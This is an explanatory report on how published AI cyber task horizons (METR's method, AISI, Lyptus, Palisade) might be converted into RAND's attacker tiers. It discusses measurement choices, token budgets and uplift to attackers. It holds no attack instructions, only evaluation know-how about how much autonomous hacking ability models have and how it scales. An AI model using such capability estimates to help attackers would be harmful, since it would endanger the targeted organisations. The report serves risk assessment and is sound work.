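# Mapping AI Cyber Task Horizons onto Tiers of Attacker Sophistication

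## What task horizons and attacker tiers measure

A cyber task horizon measures how well an AI model can hack without human help. It is the length of hacking task, in human expert working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Attacker tiers rank the people who break into computer systems, from lone amateurs to the best-resourced intelligence services. Government institutes and research groups publish horizons. Security analysts tend to think in tiers, and many AI company safety policies use them too.

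A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know which attackers its hacking ability would help, and how much. The task horizon measures how many hours an expert would need for the hacking tasks the model can do. It can't answer the company's question alone because it includes no information about the people who might use the model.

### How evaluators compute a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, developed the method for software work and published it in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks that take from one second to about 30 hours of work. It credits the idea of grading AI by human working time to a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo.

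They began with people. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (an average on a logarithmic scale, so that one very slow attempt does not dominate). For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, working on its own with software tools, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each model: an S-shaped curve, here of the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. With logarithms to base 2 it reads:

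p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h50 − log2 t)))

Here t is the task's length, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h50, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h50 is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b).

The horizon at any other success rate comes off the same curve. For 80%, the odds of success are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so

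b(log2 h50 − log2 h80) = ln 4, and therefore h80 = h50 × 2^(−ln 4 / b)

Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and b = 0.6. Since ln 4 is about 1.386, the 80% horizon lies 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 halvings below 120 minutes. That is a factor of about 5, which gives 24 minutes. The rest of its curve looks like this:

| Task length for an expert | Model's chance of success |
| --- | --- |
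| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The invented slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. A model with the same two-hour 50% horizon but b = 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, so the 50% horizon alone does not determine how long a task a model can complete at higher reliability. The model in the table would reach 95% only on tasks of about four minutes or less, and Kwa and colleagues say they could not confidently measure horizons at such high success rates.

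### What the hours mean

The hours in a horizon measure task difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or take all night. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the method ignores the time the AI takes. They formally define the horizon at success rate q as the task length at which the model's success curve passes through q. This definition gives a single length only if success falls steadily as tasks get longer.

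On METR's software tasks, AI success rates fall as tasks get longer, but unevenly. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Bands that cover equal multiples of time don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability.

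They also found something that bears on how an attacker would experience a horizon. It is natural to read "50%" as a coin toss on every attempt, in which case a patient attacker could just try again. But if attempts were independent and the fitted curve correct, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task would have come out all successes or all failures. The real figure was 83%. A model tends either to have a particular task within its reach or not, and rerunning it will often buy less than the curve suggests. (These are software tasks, and the figure could differ for hacking.)

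The length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real maintenance work on METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times. An "expert hour" in a published horizon usually means an hour of work by someone who knows the field but is new to the particular system. An intruder on an unfamiliar network is in much the same position.

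Averaging only successful attempts creates a subtler problem. On METR's two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If half the experts fail a task and the other half finish it in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. Task length is therefore a poor guide to how rare the necessary skill is, and the lack of a rare skill is often the only obstacle for weak attackers.

### From software to hacking

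Others soon applied the method to cybersecurity. In July 2025, Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used it on five existing cyber benchmarks, with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long, and found that the best models then available solved six-minute tasks half the time. The safety research firm Lyptus Research followed in 2026 with a study involving ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

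The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own suite of cyber tasks. It has timed human experts on just over a third of them and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. A higher cap raises the success rate, and a different mix of tasks could raise or lower it. The result also applies to only one model. By May 2026, the newest models were solving nearly everything in the suite, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

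Evaluators mostly use two kinds of exercise to test hacking ability. A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a self-contained puzzle in which the participant breaks into a small prepared system and retrieves a hidden string as proof. A cyber range is a simulated network where a participant can safely attempt a multi-step attack, such as AISI's 32-step attack on an imitation company. Ranges are much closer to real operations, but AISI has only two and does not compute horizons from them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out another limit of CTFs: they test only offence, not what the same models do for defenders.

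### What makes up an attacker tier

A tier groups attackers by what they can bring to an operation. The best-known scale, from the research organisation RAND, has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OC2 covers operations up to about the level of one person who is broadly capable in information security and spends several weeks and up to $10,000. This person already has personal cyber infrastructure but no prior access to the target organisation. The definition therefore includes headcount, time, money, equipment and access as well as skill.

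Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, takes such descriptions apart into six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money, and how long the attacker persists. Each has its own ladder. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and organisation from a single actor or small cluster to an institution of a hundred or more people. The attributes can vary independently, so a small extremist cell might have little money and few facilities but plenty of knowledge and patience. That is a fair warning about any single ladder of tiers, RAND's included, since real attackers need not sit on the same rung for everything. (Zhang's name for persistence is "time horizon", which has nothing to do with METR's.)

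Most company policies are vaguer. Zhang surveyed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and found descriptions of attackers that range from very specific to nearly empty. In 2024 Magic, a developer of coding models, described a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft's framework refers to a "low-skilled actor", a term that could cover many people. When Anthropic assesses misuse of its models, Claude grades an account's technical sophistication from its prompts and tool use, considering the expertise required, the operator's skill and whether the tooling is custom-made. This method works for attackers who have already used a model, but it is less useful for deciding in advance whom a new model would strengthen.

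### Uplift

The link between a model and an attacker is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than the same attacker could without it. The attacker without the model still has everything else within reach, such as search engines, ready-made hacking tools and older AI models.

A model with a given task horizon can give two people quite different uplift. Suppose a step in an attack takes an expert four hours, and the invented model from the table completes it 35% of the time. Someone who could never have managed the step alone goes from no chance to a 35% chance, assuming they can run the model and recognise when it has succeeded. An expert, who would have completed the step anyway, saves about 1.4 hours on average (35% of four hours), less the time spent setting up the model and checking its work.

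The same person can't make a first attempt both with and without the model, so researchers compare groups. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools for a set of security challenges and half did not, and the researchers analysed uplift separately for each skill tier. This kind of trial measures a person and a model working together, whereas a task horizon measures a model working alone and may understate what it can do with a competent person.

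Zhang argues that a result of this kind cannot be reliably interpreted unless it specifies an attacker, because each study measures its difference from a different starting point. This seems right for uplift but is too strong for horizons, which can be interpreted as facts about models. The problem arises when someone uses a horizon to judge danger without specifying the attacker's starting point.

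### Why the two scales do not line up

Task horizons and attacker tiers both include units of time, but a model can't be matched to a tier by comparing durations. An OC2 operation lasts several weeks, yet a horizon of several weeks is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to match one OC2 attacker.

Treating the weeks of work in an attacker tier as the task horizon a model needs can overstate the horizon required, because those weeks are a total and don't show how long the longest single task is. Several weeks of work may consist of dozens of tasks that each take an hour or two, with a person choosing what to do next. A model with a horizon of a few hours could then do much of the work, long before it could complete a weeks-long task by itself.

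It can also set the bar too low, because an operation needs more than one success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a typical attack as a chain in which adversaries identify targets and weaknesses, develop and deploy the means of attack, and then maintain their access until they achieve their goals. Suppose a chain contains six tasks, each as long as the model's 80% horizon. If the outcomes are independent and there are no second tries, the model completes all six about 26% of the time. With tasks at the 50% horizon, the figure is under 2%. Real attackers do get second tries, and a human can rescue a stuck model or pick an easier victim, so these numbers are not forecasts. But how much a failure sets back an attack depends on the target and on whether anyone is watching, and a horizon doesn't account for those conditions.

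A task horizon also doesn't measure an attacker's infrastructure, money or initial access. AISI's ranges are more demanding than its short tasks, but they start after the attacker has gained initial access, and the simulated networks are undefended. AISI says its results do not show how the measured abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. A model that can do skilled work might make some of a tier's resources cheaper by replacing hired help, but it would not replace an insider's password.

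Some definitions of dangerous AI start from attacker sophistication rather than task horizons. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, is about systems that could run multi-stage campaigns at the level of today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. For the reasons above, a model's measured horizon is not enough to determine whether it meets that description.

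As of October 2026, the published literature has no agreed way to convert task horizons into attacker tiers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, still lists models that connect cyber capabilities to real outcomes among its suggested projects. It puts two more basic jobs ahead of them: tracing how particular capabilities led to particular effects in past operations, and building a consistently coded dataset of those operations.

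Instead of converting task horizons into attacker tiers, one can ask experts to estimate the uplift directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) did this with nine cybersecurity experts, who gave two rounds of estimates for one risk model, with a discussion in between. Their estimates varied far more for some quantities than for others, and the more variable ones included the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage done. These are largely the quantities needed to work out whom AI helps and by how much. Any method will probably need some expert judgement, but experts have more to base their estimates on when a tier is defined in numbers, as RAND's levels are for people, time and money.

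## Expressing attacker tiers in hours of expert work

To compare an attacker tier with a time horizon, an assessor needs to express both in hours of skilled work. RAND's operational capacity levels can be converted to hours because each one specifies a number of people and a length of time. The calculation is easy, but the result is harder to interpret because a year-long operation by a hundred people is very different from one very long hacking task.

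### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) devised the levels for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI companies could stop others from stealing their models. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring.) Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprinted the definitions in full and applied them to the theft of research know-how. In condensed form, they are:

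| Level | People | Skill | Duration | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Example actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the target | Individual professionals; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
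| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10, or an insider | Experienced security professionals; insiders have much less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million; much less for insiders | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
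| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art in the same range of professions | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access from decades of work; the same state resources | The most capable states, for a handful of operations |

Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one it describes, so the people, time and money in the table are upper limits. Each level includes the capacities of all the levels below it, and RAND describes the five levels as thresholds along a continuum. The titles only suggest who might belong at each level, and the definition takes precedence if the two conflict.

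The levels classify operations, so one attacker can operate at several levels. A capable hacker group operates at OC2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable and at OC3 when it spends months on a chosen victim. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for their few most important operations.

RAND built the levels to judge defences. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. For each level, it scored how likely a single operation was to succeed with each attack against an average technology company with basic security. From these scores and further rounds of expert advice, it assembled five sets of protections, each meant to stop operations at the level with the same number.

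Because of this purpose, the levels group attackers who are about equally expensive to defend against, even if an AI model would help them in quite different ways. The scale also suits a single valuable target. A criminal willing to break into any one of 10,000 poorly defended firms has a good chance of succeeding somewhere, which the level of each attempt doesn't capture.

### From people and weeks to hours

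The definitions are loosely worded, so the conversion needs some assumptions. We take "several" to mean three to five, and count 8 working hours in a day, 40 in a week, 160 in a month and 2,000 in a year. We also assume that everyone works full-time on the operation from beginning to end. OC5's duration is just "years", which can reasonably be read as three to five years.

Each of the ten people in an OC3 operation then works between 3 × 160 = 480 and 5 × 160 = 800 hours from start to finish. This is the span per person. The total labour for all ten people is 4,800 to 8,000 hours.

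| Level | People | Span per person (hours) | Total labour (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | 1 | 24–40 | 24–40 |
| OC2 | 1 | 120–200 | 120–200 |
| OC3 | 10 | 480–800 | 4,800–8,000 |
| OC4 | 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | 6,000–10,000 | 6–10 million |

These ranges reflect only the vagueness of "several" and "years". OC4 has a single figure because RAND wrote "a year", but that figure is no more certain than the others. Different working habits would also change the numbers. A hobbyist who spends four three-hour evenings on an attack puts in 12 hours, half of OC1's lower figure, while a professional working 80-hour weeks would double OC2's. If OC5's "years" meant two, its span would fall to 4,000 hours and its total labour to 4 million. None of these changes would make one level's span overlap the next level's.

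Many real operations would fall between the rows. An operation with six people working for two months has a span of 320 hours and a total labour of 1,920 hours. Both figures are above OC2's ceiling and below OC3's, so this is a small OC3 operation.

Dividing each level's budget by its total labour gives between about $25 and $210 per hour, so money and labour rise more or less together. The definitions don't specify whether the budget has to cover wages. If it does, the $50 per hour at OC4 would be tight for a hundred experienced specialists and their equipment.

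Hours per person rise by a factor of between 2.5 and 5 from one level to the next. Total labour rises fivefold from OC1 to OC2 and then by a factor of 25 to 50 at each step. From OC1 to OC5, hours per person grow 250-fold (about eight doublings) and total labour grows 250,000-fold (about 18 doublings). The difference is entirely due to headcount. Anyone who extrapolates a trend in time horizons to predict when AI will reach "OC5" will therefore get a very different date depending on whether they use hours per person or total labour.

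### Which hours resemble a time horizon

Span per person is more like a time horizon than total labour is. Evaluators time one expert working through a task, and each hour builds on what the expert learned earlier. The hours that one member spends on an operation can build on each other in the same way. Total labour also counts hours that people work in parallel. If ten people each spend 100 hours on separate parts of a network, they do 1,000 hours of labour without anyone doing a 1,000-hour task.

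The distinction matters more for AI than for people because models are easy to copy. An attacker who needs more parallel hours can run more copies of a model, if they can pay for the computing, without needing a model with a longer horizon. But if a single task takes an expert 800 hours because each stage depends on the one before, ten copies working at once won't necessarily finish it.

The span is an upper limit on the length of any task that one member does alone, since nobody can spend longer on one task than on the whole operation. As with OC2's several weeks, though, the longest task may be far shorter. One member of an OC3 team might spend all 480 hours building one complex tool, while a colleague does 60 unrelated eight-hour jobs. A model with an eight-hour horizon could attempt each of the colleague's jobs if a person assigned them and checked the results, but it would probably be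 of little use for building the tool unless someone could break the work into pieces. Both members have the same span, so the span doesn't work as a threshold, and any horizon band based on these hours has the same uncertainty.

Total labour is no better as a measure. A large team spends some of its hours briefing colleagues, waiting for them and repeating their work, and a small group using AI might avoid part of that. But the people in a large team can each have a different specialism, while copies of one model tend to share the same weaknesses. 200,000 hours of the model's work might therefore leave gaps that a varied team would have filled.

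How long an attack takes also depends on the victim. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several kinds of attack feasible even at OC1, including some that exploit exposed passwords or faulty settings. These succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. An amateur may need only a fraction of OC1's 24 hours against a careless organisation, but may achieve nothing against a careful one even with the full 40.

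### Where the hours mislead

Attackers at different tiers get different amounts done in an hour. Published horizons are measured in expert hours, but an OC1 attacker has only limited expertise. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers, and the gap between amateur and expert hackers could plausibly be as large. If an amateur takes five times as long as an expert, OC1's 24 to 40 hours equal about 5 to 8 expert hours.

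At the top of the scale, the error is in the opposite direction. OC5's people are years ahead of published knowledge, and an ordinary expert might never manage some of what they do, however much time they had. RAND judged eight of its 38 kinds of attack probably infeasible at OC1 to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. More hours might not have helped the weaker attackers with these. RAND considered both whether an attacker would have the means and whether they would accept the cost and risk, so the obstacle could be skill, access or reluctance.

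The conversion works worst for insiders. OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and people inside the target organisation, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior member of the research team. An insider may act alone and need only an afternoon, because they already have access to what they want to steal. Such an operation would be OC1 if judged by hours alone. RAND puts insiders at OC3 because a robust defence against them takes about as much investment as a defence against syndicates, although the protections only partly overlap.

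This grouping makes sense for planning a company's security, but it fits poorly with the rule that each level includes the capacities of those below it. A researcher who has never hacked anything lacks the skills of an OC2 professional. RAND also scored each kind of attack for the OC3 actor most capable of it, so a real attacker may lack some of the abilities that the scores suggest. An assessor estimating uplift should treat insiders separately, because a model that supplied 800 hours of skilled work could greatly increase what a gang of three can do but would do little for an employee who can already copy the files.

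States raise a different problem because they have often done much of the work before an operation begins. RAND's budgets cover only the specific operation. An analyst might estimate that a way of breaking into a popular web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but RAND points out that a state that already has one can reuse it for much less.

Suppose an intelligence agency spends 20,000 hours developing a tool and uses it in 50 operations. That averages 400 hours per operation, but the agency might need only a few hours to adapt the tool for its next operation, while a newcomer would need all 20,000 to develop it. OC4's total of 200,000 hours leaves out earlier tool development, so it understates what a group without a state's stockpile of tools would need.

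Even so, the OC4 figures are plausible for the largest states. A hundred OC4 operations a year, each at the tier's ceiling, would occupy 10,000 people full-time and cost $1 billion. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea's reported spending of $400 million to $800 million would pay for 40 to 80 operations of this size if all of it went to them.

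Much of the labour at OC4 and OC5 isn't hacking. The hundred people at OC4 include specialists in human intelligence, who recruit and run spies, and in physical operations, but the definition gives no breakdown by role. If 60 of the hundred were hackers, the operation would involve 120,000 hours of hacking, and a cyber task horizon would not apply to the other 80,000 hours.

These other activities can matter a great deal. Twelve of RAND's 38 kinds of attack on model weights involve human intelligence or physical access, ranging from bribery to armed break-ins. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were more worried about human intelligence than about any other threat to research know-how, which can leak in casual conversation. Legal cover and the power to intercept communications are even less related to hours of work, because they come from being a state and a criminal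 gang can't acquire them by working longer.

RAND also found that experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied little on purely digital attacks but widely on spies, supply chains and physical access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split over expensive physical protections. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

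Secrecy probably explains some of the disagreement about which attacks are feasible. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The disagreement doesn't directly cast doubt on the headcounts and durations, but secrecy leaves outsiders with little to check them against, and OC5's 6 to 10 million hours is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

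### Other ways to describe an attacker

Some other schemes separate qualities that RAND combines. One is part of STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard language that governments and companies use to share information about cyber threats. A record in OASIS's *STIX 2.1* (2025) can link an attacker to their tools and the organisations they target, and can include one of seven labels for the attacker's sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator or strategic. According to *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, a copy of the definitions from version 2.0, "none" describes a complete novice, and a "strategic" attacker can influence supply chains to introduce weaknesses into products.

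The labels cover only skill. STIX records resources separately, because a brilliant attacker may have very few resources and a near-beginner may have those of an organised crime ring. This distinction would help in estimating uplift, since the first attacker might want a model for its labour and the second for its skill. But the labels contain no headcounts or durations, so they can't be converted into hours. As Zhang observes, they are mainly for tagging shared intelligence and make a poor graded scale for calibrating evaluations.

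Zhang's own taxonomy has six attributes. One of them, duration, has five tiers: under 24 hours, a day to a week, a week to a month, one to six months, and more than six months. OC1's several days fit the day-to-week tier, and OC3's several months fit the one-to-six-month tier. OC2's several weeks could fall on either side of a month. OC4 and OC5 both belong in the top tier, which doesn't distinguish one year from five. Zhang made the tiers narrower at the short end partly because AI may shorten attacks.

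The boundaries are based on data about real attackers, but the data doesn't measure their working hours. For physical attacks, Zhang used 272 terrorism cases with usable data on planning time. For hacking, Zhang used figures from the security firm Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a network before being detected. The median in 2025 was 14 days, with about 42% of intrusions lasting no more than a week and about 12% lasting over six months. Zhang acknowledges that the two datasets measure different phases, since the terrorism data covers preparation and the network data starts only after the break-in. Intruders may also be idle for most of the days they spend in a network.

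One of Zhang's worked examples describes an attacker that fits a different level on each of three measures, so assigning it any one level would misdescribe it on the other two. The attacker is a criminal group of five people with between $50,000 and $1 million and up to a week to spend on an attack. If they work a 40-hour week, each person can work at most 40 hours, which matches OC1. Their total labour is at most 200 hours, which matches OC2. Their money puts them at OC3.

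Zhang's six attributes are complex to use because five have five tiers and the sixth has four, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. An assessor would have to choose a manageable number of them before calculating any hours. RAND's levels are cruder, but each already specifies a headcount and duration, so they are more practical for a first conversion.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, classify attackers by what an attack requires. Under the method in *CEM:2022* (2022), an evaluator who finds a weakness in a product reports how much time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need to exploit it. The method gives each factor a value and uses these values to rate the "attack potential" required as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. At one grade of testing, a product fails if an attacker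 with Basic potential could exploit a weakness in it. The evaluator reports weaknesses that require more than Basic potential as residual vulnerabilities. The next grade tests resistance to attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential.

This text is still in force. It has the same content as the international standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022, as the security company atsec (2024) notes, and corrections from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board (2025) apply to the same 2022 release. For specialised hardware, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, similarly treats elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product and access to it under separate headings.

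A task horizon measures difficulty in time alone, so it doesn't capture differences in the expertise required. Suppose two weaknesses each take 40 hours to exploit. Any competent security professional could exploit one of them, but the other requires a specialist who has studied the product's internal design. Both would count as 40-hour tasks in a timed set. The Common Criteria method, which scores time and expertise separately, would give them different values for expertise and for knowledge of the product.

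The method also allows for something close to uplift. According to the manual, information and attack tools that are easy to find on the internet may substantially raise an attacker's potential. An AI model could have the same effect by supplying expertise, without changing the attacker's opportunity or equipment.

Attack potential can't replace RAND's levels, because it applies to one product at a time and has no separate factor for the size or budget of a whole operation. But an assessor could separate time from expertise in the same way when breaking an operation into steps, by recording both how long each step takes an expert and how rare that kind of expert is.

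## Measuring how long a cyber task a model can complete

The hours in an attacker tier are one half of the comparison. The other half is the model's time horizon, and published cyber horizons differ enormously, even for models of about the same age. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, found one of about an hour for AI agents that had competed in a hacking contest that March. In 2026, Lyptus Research measured a horizon of about three hours for one model, and more than ten hours for the same model with a larger token budget. The evaluators made quite different choices:

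| Source | AI tested | Whose working time | Success rate | Limit per task | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peters | Best models of mid-2025 | Fastest teams for 40 tasks, estimates for the rest | 50% | 15 or 25 actions on CTFs | 6 minutes |
| Petrov and Volkov | Contest agents, March 2025 | Median contest participant | 50% | None specified | About 1 hour |
| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | GPT-5.3 Codex | Ten security professionals | 50% | 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours |
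| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | GPT-5.3 Codex | Ten security professionals | 50% | 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes |

None of these measurements involved a defender trying to stop the AI.

### Whose working time counts

In METR's method, a model's horizon is proportional to the human completion times used to calculate it. If every task had taken people ten times as long, the same AI results would give a horizon ten times as long.

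Peters's longest tasks came from CyBench, one of his five benchmarks, which contains 40 challenges from international CTF competitions. For most of them, he used the time the first team took to submit a solution. He had no such records for his other 512 tasks, so he estimated their lengths, mostly with help from an AI model, and used the CyBench times as reference points for the other CTFs. His six-minute horizon was a tenth of what METR had found for software work, and he suspected that elite CTF teams are much faster than the developers METR hired.

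Petrov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade, took their human times from a much more ordinary group of people. They ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, a contest for which 8,129 human teams registered. They measured a challenge's length as the median time from a participant first opening it to submitting the answer. This includes time spent away from the challenge, such as sleep, so an hour may contain less than an hour of work. Peters tested models released as late as June, after the contest, so progress in AI can't explain why his horizon was ten times shorter.

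Fast solvers might explain the tenfold gap, and the contest data allow a partial test. Petrov and Volkov recalculated the horizon several times, each time counting a different share of the top-ranked teams as the experts, and the results were of a similar order of magnitude. If the speed of elite teams explained the whole gap, restricting the comparison to the best teams should have shortened the horizon more than that. The test isn't decisive, because even the top 1% includes about 80 teams, and the fastest of them on any one challenge will be well ahead of the typical one. Also, only teams that solve a challenge have a time for it, so the median solver of a hard challenge is already a strong player.

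The Lyptus study provides another check. It grew out of Peters's project, as he recounts in a comment on *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, the page for one of his grants. Peters and his colleague Jack Payne set out to fix the main weaknesses of the first attempt by getting time estimates from a security professional, running each model several times and adding tasks based on flaws in real software. The finished study had 291 tasks and reused several of the original benchmarks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an apparently machine-written summary of the study, lists the range of human times for each one:

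| Benchmark | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in the Lyptus study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginner challenges) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university contests) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| CyBench (international contests) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

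If the summary is accurate, the professionals' times for easy challenges were far longer than Peters's. This is plausible because someone working alone could need half an hour for a puzzle that the fastest of many competing teams solved in two minutes. For the hardest CyBench challenges, the professionals' times were shorter. A team may start the hardest challenge only after solving others, so the time of the first solution can include hours of unrelated work. The two studies may also have picked different tasks from each benchmark, so this comparison is rough.

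The human times probably account for a several-fold difference between six minutes and an hour, but not for all of it. Peters also gave each model only one attempt and at most 25 actions per challenge, even where the fastest team had needed many hours. In the contest, teams could build their own software for running the models, and its quality strongly affected the results. The best agent at Cyber Apocalypse came from a team that spent about 500 hours on its software, and it solved 20 of the 62 challenges. Palisade's best agent solved five, and its software couldn't interact properly with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. A horizon therefore describes a model together with its software, and a skilled attacker may get more out of a model than its evaluators did.

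The growth rate is less sensitive to the choice of humans. If all of Peters's task times were too short by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too short by that factor and the doubling time wouldn't change. This may be why his doubling time of about five months is close to the 5.7 months that Lyptus found for models released since 2024. But an assessor comparing a model with an attacker needs an accurate horizon as well as an accurate growth rate, and the studies' horizon estimates differ much more than their growth rates.

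### Success rates and token budgets

AISI found a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Lyptus found three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, a newer model from OpenAI. Much of the difference comes from the success rate, which was 80% for AISI and 50% for Lyptus. If 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for hacking, as they are for software, three hours at 50% corresponds to roughly 30 to 45 minutes at 80%. That is two or three times AISI's result, and one or two doublings of the horizon between the older model and the newer one would cover the gap.

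In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since performed well above even the faster trend, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

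All of these AISI results depend on the cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. The Lyptus study gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million on the tasks it had failed, and the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That 3.4-fold increase is about 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the study's own rate of growth.

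Some of this gain may come from the second try rather than the extra tokens. Only tasks that failed at two million tokens were rerun, so unlucky failures got another chance while lucky successes still counted. Rerunning every task at ten million tokens would have been a fairer test.

Still, other evidence suggests that bigger token budgets help. AISI ran seven models on its cyber ranges with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

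An attacker can therefore buy a token budget, and it need not cost much. RAND spent less than $20 in total when it reran its trial's challenges with AI agents. The relevant horizon for judging risk is the one measured at the budget an attacker would pay for. A horizon measured under AISI's cap would be too low for almost any attacker serious about a particular target.

### When the tasks run out

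Evaluators can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. AISI's suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, success rates across the suite are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons.

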